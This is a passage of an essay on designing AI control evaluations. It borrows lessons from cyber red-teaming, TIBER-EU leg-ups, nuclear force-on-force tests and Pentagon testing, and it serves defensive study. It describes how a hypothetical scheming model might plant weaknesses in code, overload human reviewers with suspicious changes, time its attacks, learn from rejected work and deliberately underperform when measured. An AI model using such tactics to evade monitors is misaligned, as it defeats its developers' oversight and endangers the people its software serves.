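Defenders who respond well create a different problem, because each successful response removes access the testers need for the rest of the test. CISA's *Enhancing Cyber Resilience* (November 2024) describes a test of about three months at a critical infrastructure organisation. The defenders spent several weeks removing the red team, until it held only four machines. The red team and its contacts in the organisation then decided that the defenders should stand down and report what they saw without blocking it, so the rest of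 the test could no longer measure whether they could stop an attack, only what they noticed.

| Organisation tested | What the defenders did | Help given to the red team | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Government services organisation, 2026 | Received alerts but did not act on them | None reported | Lost control of its domain |
| Water utility, 2026 | Isolated the first three machines after 10, 2 and 20 minutes | Access to one internal machine | Lost control of its domain after the restart |
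| Federal agency, tested in 2023 | Had no effective response in the first five months | None reported | Lost control of its domain |
| Critical infrastructure organisation, published in 2024 | Removed much of the red team's access over several weeks | Defenders eventually stopped blocking it | Lost control of its domain and some sensitive systems |

The final outcomes in the last column are nearly the same for all four, so they leave out most of what the tests revealed. Only the middle columns distinguish an organisation that never noticed an attack from one that stopped it and then helped it continue.

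### Leg-ups

The ECB's framework treats such help as a normal part of a test, but the *TIBER-EU Red Team Test Report Guidance* (2025) allows a leg-up only when the red team cannot advance on its own and has no reasonable alternative. The team may have run out of time, may not know how the firm works, or may have met a defence it can't get past, as at Organisation B. Even the ECB's minimum of 12 weeks of active testing is short for an attack on a bank, particularly when the red team has to divide it among several scenarios.

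To get a leg-up, the red team needs the agreement of both the white team and the test manager, who works for the authority that oversees the test. According to the ECB, they should discuss likely leg-ups before the attack begins and consult the intelligence provider. The red team's plan then states what each leg-up is, who must grant it and by when. mnemonic also agrees on a trigger for each one, such as a full week of searching without success. Early agreement helps because some leg-ups take weeks to prepare. If the white team hurriedly creates an account for the red team and calls it "Test Account", the blue team may guess what is going on.

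The test manager's agreement matters because the red team wants to reach its flags, while a firm whose defences are holding may prefer to leave things as they are. The test manager is independent of the firm and can refuse to recognise a test if the firm is not conducting it in what the ECB calls the right spirit.

mnemonic recommends the smallest leg-up that will keep the scenario moving. It prefers to ask for information, then for help with a task, and only as a last resort for direct access. The red team should first try to do the work itself, because the attempt gives the blue team a chance to notice it. mnemonic would refuse any leg-up that switches off a defence or hands over a flag. By that standard, CISA's decision to have the defenders stand down in the test published in 2024 went too far, although it allowed the exercise to continue.

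In one of mnemonic's tests, the red team spent weeks trying to get in through a client's few internet-facing servers. The white team gave it some information about the servers, which did not help. The red team then asked the white team to open a way in on one of them. The authority agreed, and the red team completed the whole scenario from there. mnemonic expects some readers to call this cheating and replies that the purpose of the test is for the client to learn as much as possible. That is a good answer, provided that nobody later claims the red team broke in without help.

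The records are supposed to prevent such claims. The European Union's *Content of the red team test report* (2025), an annex to the regulation on these tests, requires the red team to list every leg-up it received. Under the ECB's guidance, the summary for senior managers must also mention the use of leg-ups, and under its *TIBER-EU Test Summary Report Guidance* (2025), the overall account of the test should include them too. The red team should add what it could have done with more time. mnemonic gives each leg-up a code and records it separately for each scenario, since a leg-up in one scenario does not carry over to another.

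A leg-up makes the result conditional. If the red team captures a flag after receiving an employee's account, the firm has learned that someone with such an account could reach the target, but it still needs other evidence about how easily an attacker could get the account. If the red team fails even with the account, that is better news than if it had been stopped at the outer defences, because the firm has some evidence that its inner defences would hold if the outer ones failed. A report that left out the leg-up would make the outer defences look weaker than they were if the red team succeeded, and would hide the strength of the inner defences if it failed.

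### The model as an insider

In a control evaluation, the red team takes over the account and permissions that the developer has already given the model, so this starting access is not an unfair advantage. The evaluators do have to assume that the model is hostile, whereas security testers assume that an intruder, who is hostile by definition, has already got in.

An adversary with legitimate access is an insider, so the closest security precedent for a control evaluation is a test against a disloyal employee. This affects which defences are likely to help. Organisation B's software raised alerts because three workstations ran malicious programs. A coding agent that wanted to plant a weakness could put it into a change that someone had asked it to write, without running anything unusual. The utility's ability to isolate a machine within minutes would help little until a reviewer recognised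 that the change was harmful.

Organisations therefore protect themselves against insiders partly by limiting what one person can do alone. A bank may require a second employee to approve a large payment, whether or not the first seems suspicious. Similarly, the billing company already prevents its agent from approving its own changes. A control evaluation can test whether this review works when the author of a change is trying to mislead the reviewer.

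The tests at the two organisations also suggest that evaluators should not limit the red team to the model's initial permissions. At the utility, the red team started with one internal machine and gained control of the domain. An agent might likewise turn modest access into much more, so the red team should be free to try. If it succeeds, the report should say which permissions it started with and which it gained. Evaluators can still use leg-ups later in the test, for instance to see how a human reviewer would handle a harmful change that the monitoring program had missed.

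The comparison with employees has limits. A company can question an employee it suspects, and the fear of dismissal or prison may deter others. Nobody knows whether threats would deter a scheming model. But a company can record everything a model writes at work, which few employees would tolerate, and it can run the model again on the same task to see whether it behaves differently. An employee can carry documents home or meet an accomplice after work, whereas a model has to act through the connections it has been given. The developer can inspect those connections and remove any the model doesn't need.

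### What the result means

The chance of harm is the chance that the model tries times the chance that it succeeds if it tries. Suppose a developer believes there is a 10% chance that its model will try to plant a weakness over a year of use. Suppose also that a model that tried would have a 2% chance of succeeding during the year. The chance of harm is then 0.1 × 0.02 = 0.002, or one in 500. A control evaluation assumes that the model is trying, which sets the first factor to 1, so its result is 1 × 0.02 = 0.02, or one in 50.

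If the developer's estimate of 10% is right, the reported figure is ten times the actual chance of harm. The advantage of the reported figure is that it doesn't depend on that estimate. A colleague who thought the model had a 50% chance of trying would put the chance of harm at 0.01 instead of 0.002, but would accept the same result from the evaluation. The chance that the model tries can't exceed 1, so if the reported figure is correct, the chance of harm can't be higher than 0.02.

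The second factor has to cover the whole period in question. If each attempt had a 2% chance of success, and the model made 50 independent attempts without anyone stopping it, the chance of at least one success would be about 64%. The red team must also be free to choose when to attack. A model that waited until the reviewer was overworked could do better than one that attacked at random times, and 0.02 would then be too low. Even a well-designed test gives only an estimate from a limited number of trials.

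The same calculation helps with the water utility. The attack from outside failed, which suggests that an intruder was fairly unlikely to get in unnoticed, although one test can't establish how unlikely. Once inside, the red team took control of the domain. A manager would have to read about both stages to see how much depended on the first 20 minutes. The assumed breach alone might suggest that the utility was no better defended than Organisation A.

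### The cost of assuming the worst

Critics could object that this assumption makes safeguards needlessly expensive, because the developer pays for them whether or not its model is hostile. Suppose a planted weakness would cost the billing company $50 million, and an extra reviewer, at $400,000 a year, would cut a hostile model's annual chance of success from 2% to 1%. If the model were certainly hostile, the reviewer would prevent an expected loss of $500,000 a year and would be worth hiring. If there is only a 10% chance that the model is hostile, the expected saving falls to $50,000, an eighth of what the reviewer costs. A company would therefore spend too much if it treated the result of a control evaluation, which assumes a hostile model, as the actual chance of harm.

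But the assumption only sets the conditions of the test. When the company decides what to spend, it can still multiply the result by its own estimate of how likely the model is to be hostile. It can't reliably measure that likelihood, though, because a scheming model would try to pass any test of its inclinations. A rough guess may be good enough when the possible damage is small. If the damage could ruin the company or fall on people who never agreed to the risk, such as the hospitals' patients, planning for a hostile model seems wiser than relying on a guess. The US nuclear regulator took a similar position when it kept the violent insider in its threat model despite the industry's complaints about cost.

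Many of the repairs may also be cheap. eWEEK points out that CISA did not identify any previously unknown software flaw at either organisation. The weaknesses lay in settings, passwords and permissions that staff could check for themselves. WaterISAC attributes the utility's quick response to its knowledge of what normal activity looked like and its defenders' authority to act, not to a bigger budget. A control evaluation could lead to similarly cheap improvements. If it showed that an agent had a permission it never used, withdrawing that permission would also limit the damage from an honest mistake. The objection is stronger against safeguards that delay all of the model's work or set off many false alarms, and a developer should have to justify those separately.

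### Whether the model is hostile at all

Developers may also lose interest in whether the model is hostile. A company whose safeguards do well in a control evaluation may see little reason to pay for research into the model's goals. That would be a mistake, because a developer that knew its model was hostile would have good reason to stop using it, even if the model had only a 2% chance of defeating the safeguards. A more capable model could have a 20% chance against the same safeguards, and a company that had neglected the question of hostility would have nothing else to rely on.

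This is a risk in how companies spend their money, and the method doesn't require them to take it. CISA assumed a breach at the utility only after testing whether the defenders would notice a real one, and it published both results. A developer can likewise report what it knows about the model's inclinations alongside the control evaluation's result, and say so if it knows very little.

Safeguards can also provide evidence that a model is hostile. If a monitor catches a model trying to plant a weakness during ordinary work, the developer learns more about its goals than it could from most staged tests, although investigators would still have to rule out a mistake. A long period without alarms is much weaker evidence, because the monitor may simply be missing what the model does. For example, Organisation A's staff had not found an intruder while CISA was reading their email.

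## Setting up the teams and the rules between them

Once the evaluators have chosen an adversary and its starting point, they must decide who will play it, who will defend, and what information and resources each side may use. These choices can change the result as much as the quality of the safeguards does.

### Who does what

The ECB divides the work of testing a bank among five parties. Three have clear counterparts in a control evaluation.

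| Role | In a bank's test | In a control evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| Red team | Testers, usually from outside, who imitate real attackers | People or programs that choose the model's actions |
| Blue team | All staff and suppliers who don't know about the test | Engineers who design the safeguards, and the monitors and reviewers that run them |
| White team | A few insiders who manage the test | Staff who keep the test's secrets, supply ordinary work and settle disputes |
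| Threat-intelligence provider | An outside firm that studies likely attackers | No settled counterpart; staff who measure the model's capabilities and collect incident reports come closest |
| Supervising authority | A public body, such as a central bank, that appoints a test manager | No settled counterpart |

According to the ECB's *TIBER-EU Control Team Guidance* (2025), the white team should be as small as possible and work separately from the red team, the blue team and the intelligence provider. It still needs a way to find out what the blue team has noticed. The ECB expects a test to take at least 60 weeks from preparation to closure, and its weekly estimates add up to roughly 410 to 950 hours for the white team's leader alone.

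An AI company may want to save those hours by letting the engineers who built the monitoring program also choose the attacks and judge the results. Even honest engineers will tend to choose attacks they have already thought of, which are the ones they built the program to catch.

The ECB also encourages authorities to separate the people who guide a test from those who regularly supervise the bank. A bank that expected its test manager to punish it for a weakness would have little reason to help find one. If governments ever oversee control evaluations, they will face the same problem.

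### What the red team knows

Security testers call a test black-box if the red team knows nothing about the defences, grey-box if it knows some things, and white-box if it knows everything. A bank's red team gets the intelligence provider's research and perhaps a leg-up, but it normally doesn't know what the bank's security software can detect, because a criminal group wouldn't know either.

In a control evaluation, the red team should normally know everything about how the safeguards work, including what the monitoring program looks for and how suspicious a change must be to trigger an alert. The reason comes from cryptography. In 1883, the linguist Auguste Kerckhoffs wrote that a military cipher should stay secure even if the enemy learned its design. Only the key, a piece of information that users can easily change, should have to stay secret.

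A model has several ways to learn about the safeguards around it. The billing company's agent can read all the company's code, which may include the monitoring program. It may have read about similar safeguards in its training data, and it can see which of its changes reviewers reject. The company can try to block these sources of information, but it can't easily check what the model knows, since a scheming model would have reason to hide its knowledge.

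Anything the company chooses afresh each day corresponds to the secret key in Kerckhoffs's principle. The red team is allowed to know that a reviewer checks one change in fifty at random, but not which one she will check. If the agent could predict her choice, for instance by reading the file that stores it, the red team should have that file too.

A red team with full knowledge of the safeguards can make them look weaker than they would be against a model that knows little about them. Evaluators can measure how much secrecy helps by running the test twice, once with full knowledge and once with only what the model could easily find out. For safety decisions, the company should rely on the full-knowledge result, because it may never learn that its secrets have leaked.

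The blue team needs to know what it must protect, but it shouldn't know exactly what the red team will plant. If it knew which harmless marker stood for a hidden weakness, it could search for the marker and stop every attack in the test without getting any better at finding real weaknesses.

### Who moves last

The team that moves last can respond to what the other team has already done. Suppose the billing company's red team writes 100 harmful changes, and 30 get past the safeguards. The blue team studies them and adjusts the monitoring program until only 5 of the same 100 get through. The red team then studies the adjusted program, writes 100 different changes and gets 18 past it.

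The company should report 18%, because a model in daily use would also choose its changes after the safeguards were in place. The 5% figure measures only how well the blue team repairs flaws that somebody has shown it, and as Anderson warned, such repairs may leave other flaws open.

The blue team should therefore freeze its safeguards before the round that counts. It may still respond to an attack in progress if it would have time to do so in real life. For example, if the next release is two weeks away, the company could find a hidden weakness before then. But the blue team has to find it unaided. If the white team reveals that an attack has taken place, the test no longer measures whether the blue team would have noticed.

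More rounds usually improve both sides. Early rounds tend to reveal careless mistakes, while later ones are more likely to reveal flaws in the design. The evaluators should agree on the number of rounds beforehand, because a company that can stop whenever it likes will be tempted to stop after a good result.

In a bank's test, the blue team learns about the attack only after it ends. The blue team then replays the attack with the red team and does "purple teaming", in which the two teams work together. Staff can learn a lot from this, but it comes too late to show whether they would have noticed the attack by themselves.

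### Whether to warn the defenders

Under the ECB's rules, the authority may withhold the attestation for a test if the bank improperly tells its blue team about it. The attestation is a certificate that lets authorities elsewhere in the EU recognise the test.

Control evaluators can't keep a test completely secret, because the blue team's engineers have to revise their safeguards between rounds. But the evaluators can keep the reviewers from knowing which changes come from the red team and, preferably, when the test takes place.

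The white team can mix the attacks into the reviewer's ordinary work, but only sparingly. If one change in ten were harmful, even a reviewer who had received no warning would soon become suspicious. In normal operation she might go months without seeing a harmful change, and her attention might drift. A realistic test therefore needs to spread a few attacks over a long period.

### How much effort each side may spend

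A red team given two days to attack safeguards that engineers spent six months building will probably fail, and its failure will reveal little. Outside teams often get little time. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), the three researchers who investigated the attack on Hugging Face spent six days at OpenAI in total. They had so much material that they handed much of the analysis to AI agents, which they considered far less reliable than human researchers. They were investigating an incident rather than attacking safeguards, but a red team with so little time would also have to work less thoroughly.

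The evaluators should set the red team's working time, computing power and number of attempts in advance. The number of attempts needs its own limit because it can matter more than skill. If the red team can try a thousand versions of a harmful change on a copy of the monitoring program, it may find one that passes by luck. The red team should be allowed to do this only if the real model could. For example, an agent that can run the monitoring program on a build machine could test its changes in the same way, so its red team should be allowed to as well.

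The blue team also needs separate budgets for building its safeguards and for running them, because a company pays the running costs every day for as long as it uses the model.

### A limit on what the blue team may block

Evaluators set a usefulness limit so that the blue team can't win simply by blocking everything. The limit defines how much legitimate work the safeguards must let through, how quickly, and how much staff time they may use. At the billing company, it might require that 95% of honest changes get through within one working day, with one reviewer. Evaluators can then compare safeguards under the same limit.

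False alarms use up the reviewer's time. Suppose the company's forty agents propose 1,000 changes a day, nearly all of them honest, and the reviewer can read 20. The blue team can choose between two settings for the monitoring program:

- The sensitive setting flags 80 changes a day and catches 90% of harmful ones. The reviewer can read only a quarter of the flagged changes, so if she picks them at random, a harmful change has a 0.9 × 0.25 = 22.5% chance of reaching her.
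- The less sensitive setting flags only 20 changes a day and catches 60% of harmful ones. The reviewer reads all 20, so a harmful change has a 60% chance of reaching her.

The sensitive setting looks better when the evaluators test the program alone, but works much worse when they include the reviewer. False alarms hid CISA's attack on the government services organisation in much the same way.

The company also has to decide what to do with the 60 flagged changes nobody reads. If it lets them through, it may let harmful changes through. If it holds them for a reviewer, it delays 6% of its changes every day and breaks its own limit. It could hire three more reviewers at $400,000 a year each, which would raise the chance of a harmful change reaching a reviewer to 90%. Managers can reasonably disagree about whether that is worth $1.2 million a year, but the test should at least show them the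 choice.

The red team should also be free to overload the reviewer. An agent could propose dozens of harmless changes that look suspicious, then send the harmful one once she has fallen behind. The white team should choose the honest work for the test from the company's own records, because the blue team might pick simple tasks that rarely cause false alarms and so make its safeguards look less disruptive than they are.

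### A guard with two targets

A small game shows how these rules can affect which defence looks best. A guard can protect only one of two targets, the first worth 10 to the defender and the second worth 4. If the attacker chooses the unguarded target, the defender loses that target's value; otherwise, the defender loses nothing. The guard could be a reviewer who has time each day to check either changes to the software or the agents' use of the test database.

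If the defender makes the obvious choice and always guards the first target, an attacker who knows this will attack the second, and the defender will lose 4. An attacker who picks at random will choose the guarded target half the time, so the defender will lose only 2 on average.

The defender could instead choose at random each day, guarding the first target with probability *p*. An attack on the first target then costs 10 × (1 − *p*) on average, and an attack on the second costs 4 × *p*. The best choice of *p* makes these equal, so that the attacker gains nothing by preferring either target:

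10 × (1 − *p*) = 4 × *p*, so *p* = 10/14 = 5/7

The average loss is then 4 × 5/7, or about 2.9, whichever target the attacker chooses.

| Defence | Average loss to an attacker who knows the defence | Average loss to an attacker who picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Always guard the first target | 4 | 2 |
| Guard the first target with probability 5/7 | About 2.9 | About 2.9 |

A red team that picks targets at random would report that always guarding the first target is better, because that defence loses 2 instead of 2.9. A red team that knew the defence would report the opposite. If the company believed the red team that picks at random, it would choose the defence that loses 4 to a well-informed model over the one that loses 2.9.

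A weak red team can mislead a company that is comparing defences, because it may make some look too good by more than others. In this game, the weak red team halves the apparent loss from one defence and leaves the apparent loss from the other unchanged. An ignorant red team might improve if it played several rounds, since it would eventually notice that the guard never left the first target, but extra rounds would not help a red team that lacked skill.

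The game also shows why the company has to keep the equivalent of Kerckhoffs's key secret. The attacker may know that the guard protects the first target five days in seven, but must not know where the guard is today. An attacker who knew that would always attack the other target, and the average loss would be 5/7 × 4 + 2/7 × 10, or about 5.7, which is worse than if the guard had never left the first target.

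### Who employs the red team

Red-team members who would benefit from a good result may try less hard or choose attacks they expect to fail. The ECB requires banks to use an outside intelligence provider and strongly encourages them to hire outside testers too. Banks can use their own staff as testers only in exceptional circumstances and with the test manager's approval, and banks that EU law classes as significant can't do so.

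Where internal testers are allowed, the team must have a leader and at least two other members, all of whom have worked for the bank or its group's IT provider for at least a year. None of them may belong to the team that responds to incidents. A bank that used internal testers in its last two tests must use external testers for the next. The ECB recommends that any internal team include an experienced outsider.

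One of the ECB's concerns is that internal testers already know what the bank's defences can detect, which makes the test less like an attack from outside. In a control evaluation, this knowledge is an advantage, because the red team is supposed to have it. The ECB's other concerns still apply, since internal testers get used to their own systems, may be less open about what they find, and can have conflicts of interest. It therefore makes sense for an AI developer to use a mixed team, in which insiders explain the safeguards and outsiders lead the attack.

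The US nuclear industry had a long argument about such conflicts of interest. In 2004 the Nuclear Energy Institute hired Wackenhut, a security company, to supply and manage the attackers for the NRC's mock attacks. Wackenhut also employed the guards at about half of the country's nuclear power plants, so its attackers would often face its own guards. POGO and GAO both questioned whether the attackers could be independent. Earlier that year, the Energy Department's inspector general had reported that guards from a Wackenhut subsidiary saw simulations of the planned attacks before a 2003 drill at Y-12, a nuclear weapons plant in Tennessee.

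The NRC answered that it designed the exercises and judged the results itself, and that no attacker could take part in an exercise at the plant where he normally worked. In 2005 Congress required the NRC to reduce any conflict of interest that could affect the results. The NRC's precautions deal fairly well with rigged plans and biased judging, but less well with an attacker who doesn't try very hard, because a judge can't easily tell whether an attack failed for lack of effort or because the defence was good. An AI developer has a similar problem if it uses the model it distrusts as the red team, since that model may hold back to keep the safeguards weak.

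### Evaluators inside AI companies

In September 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside their companies. In principle, such evaluators could combine an insider's knowledge with an outsider's independence. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) describes access comparable to an employee's, which would let evaluators watch models in training and talk to staff. Anthropic chose the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator, and the work includes red teaming and testing safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years.

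More than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, signed a public letter on the day of the announcement. According to AFP's *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they wrote that AI companies should not own or govern their evaluators or have other significant business with them, and that no payment should depend on the findings.

Accenture has other business with Anthropic. Anthropic (2025) had earlier announced that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture employees would receive training on Claude, Anthropic's AI model. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) points out that Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Such an evaluator could lose far more than the evaluation contract by upsetting its client. *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General-Purpose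 AI* (Koivula and Tlaie, 2025) gives the example of Arthur Andersen, which overlooked signs of fraud at the energy company Enron while auditing its accounts and earning millions from it in consulting fees.

Anthropic replies that the work is urgent and that there is no settled way to fund it yet. It says the money should come from pooled or government sources in the long term. It chose Accenture partly because the firm knows how businesses use AI. ITPro's *Anthropic moves fast on AI safety concerns with Accenture "embedded evaluator" partnership* adds that the arrangement is not exclusive and that Anthropic plans to bring in other evaluators. One may be METR, a non-profit research organisation that would use its own funds.

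This is a reasonable answer to the question of who pays for the evaluation, and payment as such was not among the letter's objections. It is a weaker answer to the objection about Accenture's other business. That objection would remain even if a government paid. Additional evaluators would help if they examined some of the same safeguards and could publish disagreements. A non-profit's independence can also be disputed. Critics have questioned METR's because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, although METR says it takes no money from AI companies or their executives.

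The companies and their evaluators also disagreed about who controls publication. Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* cites people familiar with the talks who said that in early October both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, partly to protect trade secrets. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and that evaluators it had previously worked with decided what to publish. It reserved the right to approve reports by new evaluators. OpenAI said it removed confidential information but did not seek to approve whole reports, and that evaluators could disclose whether it had made major cuts.

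In November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations. One of them, Apollo Research, will do something close to a control evaluation by examining whether OpenAI's models could secretly work against the company and whether the safeguards would detect it. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Apollo will have six people inside the company for four months. Another of the four, Transluce, will spend six weeks examining OpenAI's tests of its models' behaviour, but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

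Critics said this fell well short of the "employee-like access" that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September. Mother Jones, whose parent organisation has sued OpenAI, reported that the company can in many cases approve each member of the evaluators' teams and choose which employees they talk to. In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, objected that no evaluator could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet, that it expects to deepen its relationships with the evaluators, and that they can ask to speak to other employees.

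A bank also chooses its testers and pays them, so neither practice alone makes a test worthless. But a bank also has to satisfy a test manager from a public authority, who can reject the test's scope or refuse to recognise the test. An evaluator at an AI company has to negotiate its access with that company, and has little to bargain with if the company refuses. The evaluator can at least tell readers what it asked for and did not get. Apollo's terms with OpenAI allow some of this. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, but if OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo may say so and explain how that limits its conclusions.

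## Making the red team stand in for the model's best strategy

A control evaluation measures how often the red team defeats the safeguards, but the developer needs to know how often the model would. The developer can use the measurement to judge this only if the stand-in assumption holds, meaning that the red team does at least as well as the model could.

### What the assumption requires

Imagine that the model tries as hard as it can to capture a flag, with the permissions and over the period set out in the threat model. Call its chance of success *m*, and call the red team's chance under the same conditions *r*. The stand-in assumption is that

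*r* ≥ *m*

If the red team's strategy is at least as likely to succeed as the model's best one, and the red team's chance of success is 2%, the model's chance is at most 2%. Otherwise, the model's chance could be much higher, and the test result can't be used to estimate how much.

The red team doesn't have to use the same attack the model would. Suppose the red team gets a weakness into the billing company's software using a misleading comment, while the model would have hidden one in a software library. The safeguards have failed either way, and the important measure is how often they fail.

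Nobody can measure *m* directly, because a scheming model won't necessarily do its best on request. But evaluators can split the assumption into parts and check most of them separately.

| Part | The red team falls short if | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Skill | The model can devise attacks that the red team can't | Give both the same practice attacks and compare the results |
| Knowledge of the defences | The model can read something the red team never saw | Compare the model's access with the red team's briefing |
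| Number of attempts | The model gets more chances in a year than the red team gets in the test | Count the model's tasks across all its copies |
| Feedback after failure | The model learns why an attempt failed and the red team doesn't | List every message the model receives about rejected work |
| Search effort | The model can spend more time or computing power on planning | Compare the two budgets |
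| Coordination | Copies of the model work together while the red team plays only one | Compare the number of copies each side controls |
| Law and ethics | The red team refuses to do something the model would do | List the forbidden steps and decide how to allow for them |

Evaluators can check most of these rows using only company records and the rules of the test. Skill is the hardest to check because the model may hide how skilled it is.

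The last row is easy to forget. The ECB requires a bank's red team to state which techniques it may not use, how far it may go in deceiving staff and how it will protect their privacy. A red team may not blackmail a reviewer, for example. If the model could plausibly do so, the white team can assume that the blackmail worked, let the red team continue from there, and record this as a leg-up.

A red team's advantages in some areas can make up for its weaknesses in others. CeSIA's *Control Evaluations*, a textbook chapter from a French AI safety centre, lists three advantages that a red team has over a real scheming model. The red team can spend weeks or months on an attack that the model might have to improvise, has complete information about the safeguards, and can learn from its failures, whereas a model caught attacking would probably be shut down immediately. CeSIA concludes that even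 human red teams can probably devise attacks at least as good as a scheming model's.

This is a good argument for models whose skill is close to the red team's. But its point about failure assumes that the company recognises a failed attack. A reviewer who finds a weakness in the agent's code will often take it for an ordinary bug, since honest agents write bugs too. She rejects the change and explains why, and the agent continues working with more information than it had before. Extra time also can't always replace skill. A mediocre chess player given a week for every move would play better than usual but probably still lose to a grandmaster.

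### The Pentagon's red teams

Military testers have struggled with this problem for years, even though they have intelligence about the attackers they imitate. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E), the Pentagon office that judges whether weapons would work in combat, also assesses how well military networks would withstand other states' hackers. Red teams have to stand in for those hackers.

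ExecutiveGov reported that after more than 50 assessments in fiscal year 2018, DOT&E found that its red teams still fell short of the most capable attackers. The most frequent gaps, according to a later DOT&E report quoted by Breaking Defense (2022), included too little time on the network, limited tools, unrealistic rules of engagement and no end-to-end plan for a coherent campaign. DOT&E's *Cyber Assessment Program (CAP)* reported that in fiscal 2022, shortages of staff and resources still limited the Pentagon's ability to test itself against red teams portraying other states. A year later, DOT&E said it needed more red-team resources because military commands were asking for more realistic exercises.

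In March 2026, DOT&E was still calling for more trained red-team staff to meet growing demand, this time in *Test and Evaluation Resources*. It also wanted test teams to have more expertise in cloud systems, unusual network protocols, systems that exchange data by radio, and the use of AI in cyber attack and defence, so that the Pentagon could defend itself better against advanced states. DOT&E's *FY 2025 Annual Report* (2026) includes networks and subsystems that were off-limits to cyber testers among the limitations of the year's tests.

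Most of these complaints correspond to a row of the table. Too little time on the network limits search effort, poor tools limit skill, and unrealistic rules of engagement impose limits on the red team that an enemy wouldn't face. The Pentagon has known about these gaps since at least 2018 and has far more money than any AI company's red team. A developer should therefore hesitate to claim that a few people working for a few weeks can match its model.

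DOT&E also worries about physical stand-ins. The Navy tests its ships' defences against the GQM-163, a supersonic target that stands in for an anti-ship missile. DOT&E wants this target to fly the evasive manoeuvres that real missiles fly, because a ship could otherwise pass without showing that it can hit a missile that dodges. According to DOT&E, one of its units certifies such stand-ins and helps acquire foreign equipment for developing them. In fiscal 2025, DOT&E rejected one test plan and one longer-term test strategy because there weren't enough resources to check that the simulations were realistic.

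Control evaluators should likewise test their red team before they rely on it. They have one advantage over the Navy, because the developer owns the actual adversary, the model, and can measure it at any time. But unlike a missile, the model could deliberately underperform when measured.

### The flaw hypothesis method

A red team that tries whatever comes to mind leaves no record of what it overlooked. Weissman (1995), in *Handbook for the Computer Security Certification of Trusted Systems*, describes a more systematic approach, the flaw hypothesis method, which he had developed more than twenty years earlier. It has four stages, which might go as follows at the billing company:

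1. **Generate hypotheses.** The team studies the system and writes down every flaw it suspects. One hypothesis might be that reviewers don't read files that a program has generated automatically, because these are long and dull.
2. **Confirm them.** The team ranks the hypotheses by how likely each flaw is to exist and how much damage it could do, then checks the most promising, mostly on paper. The company's records show that reviewers usually approve generated files within seconds.
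3. **Generalise.** The team asks why the flaw exists and where else the same cause might operate. If reviewers skip generated files because of their length, they may also skip long updates to software libraries.
4. **Eliminate.** The team recommends a repair or, if that is impractical, some other precaution. The build machines could generate the files themselves instead of accepting the agent's copies.

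Weissman lists ten productive sources of hypotheses, starting with flaws in similar systems. Another is the point where two parts of a system meet, because managers seldom make anyone responsible for it. At the billing company, one engineer may look after the monitoring program and another the reviewers' schedule, while nobody checks what happens when the program sends more alerts than the reviewers can read. Weissman also recommends examining the place where programmers write the software. He describes a classic attack in which the intruder plants code in the source files and waits for a routine update to install it. A coding agent wouldn't need to break in to try this, since it works on the source files every day.

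Checking the hypotheses is slow. Weissman estimates that one person can check 10 to 20 a month, and that the best team is about four people working for no more than six months, after which they burn out. Even if the team did nothing else, it would check at most 480 hypotheses, so how it ranks them matters. A list of the unchecked hypotheses would help outsiders judge how thorough the search was.

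Weissman would rather have testers look for flaws than chase what he calls "booty". In the early 1980s, he writes, a highly sensitive agency gave a team a week to reach a dummy file. Within an hour the team had found the flaws it expected and planted code to get around the access controls. A small mistake in the code set off a runaway printing loop, which the team had to fix from another terminal while the agency's observer watched. The agency stopped the test at once. It had learned that it was vulnerable but still needed a proper assessment of its flaws.

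Control evaluators can't give up flags altogether, because they want to know how often an attack would succeed. But they can have the red team search for flaws first and then combine the best ones into complete attacks. Weissman calls combining flaws "beading" and says it has led to many unusual and damaging break-ins.

Weissman thinks such a test can put a reasonable bound on the knowledge and experience an attacker would need. Like Anderson in 1972, Weissman doesn't claim that it can show a system to be free of flaws. Evaluators can claim something close to this from a control evaluation if they know how the model's knowledge and experience compare with the bound.

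### Why repairs help so little

Weissman cites an earlier study whose testers used his method on an IBM operating system that people had expected to be difficult. They found more than twenty flaws in under ten hours and said that only lack of time had kept them from finding more. The number of flaws a team finds may therefore depend more on how long it looks than on how many there are.

Ross Anderson, a Cambridge computer scientist (not the James Anderson of the 1972 report), used a simple calculation in *Why Information Security is Hard* (2001) to show why this favours attackers. His example is a large program with 1,000,000 flaws, each of which would take a tester 1,000,000,000 hours on average to find. An attacker with a day job can spend 1,000 hours a year looking, while a defender with a large staff spends 10,000,000.

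Each flaw is almost impossible to find, but there are so many that somebody finds one of them every 1,000 hours on average:

1,000,000 flaws ÷ 1,000,000,000 hours = 1 flaw per 1,000 hours

The attacker can therefore expect to find one flaw in the first year. The defender can expect to find 10,000,000 ÷ 1,000 = 10,000. But the chance that these include the attacker's flaw is only

10,000,000 ÷ 1,000,000,000 = 0.01, or 1%

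The paper's figures for the defender, 100,000 flaws found and a 10% chance of knowing the attacker's flaw, don't follow from its own assumptions, because reaching them would take 100,000,000 hours. The correction strengthens Ross Anderson's argument, since the defender does ten times worse than he thought. After ten years, the attacker can expect to have found ten flaws, and the defender has only about a 10% chance of knowing any given one of them.

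In a control evaluation, the model is the attacker, and the red team searches for flaws on the defender's behalf. If the red team spent ten million hours finding 10,000 of a system's million flaws, and the blue team repaired them, 990,000 would remain. The model would then need about 1,010 hours to find one, instead of 1,000.

The red team is still useful, because measuring the safeguards is much easier than repairing them. To show that an attacker with 1,000 hours can probably get in, a red team needs only about 1,000 hours, and it doesn't matter which flaw it finds. The asymmetry therefore doesn't undermine the stand-in assumption, which concerns the chance of success. The danger is that a company will repair everything on the red team's list and then assume that the model has nothing left to find.

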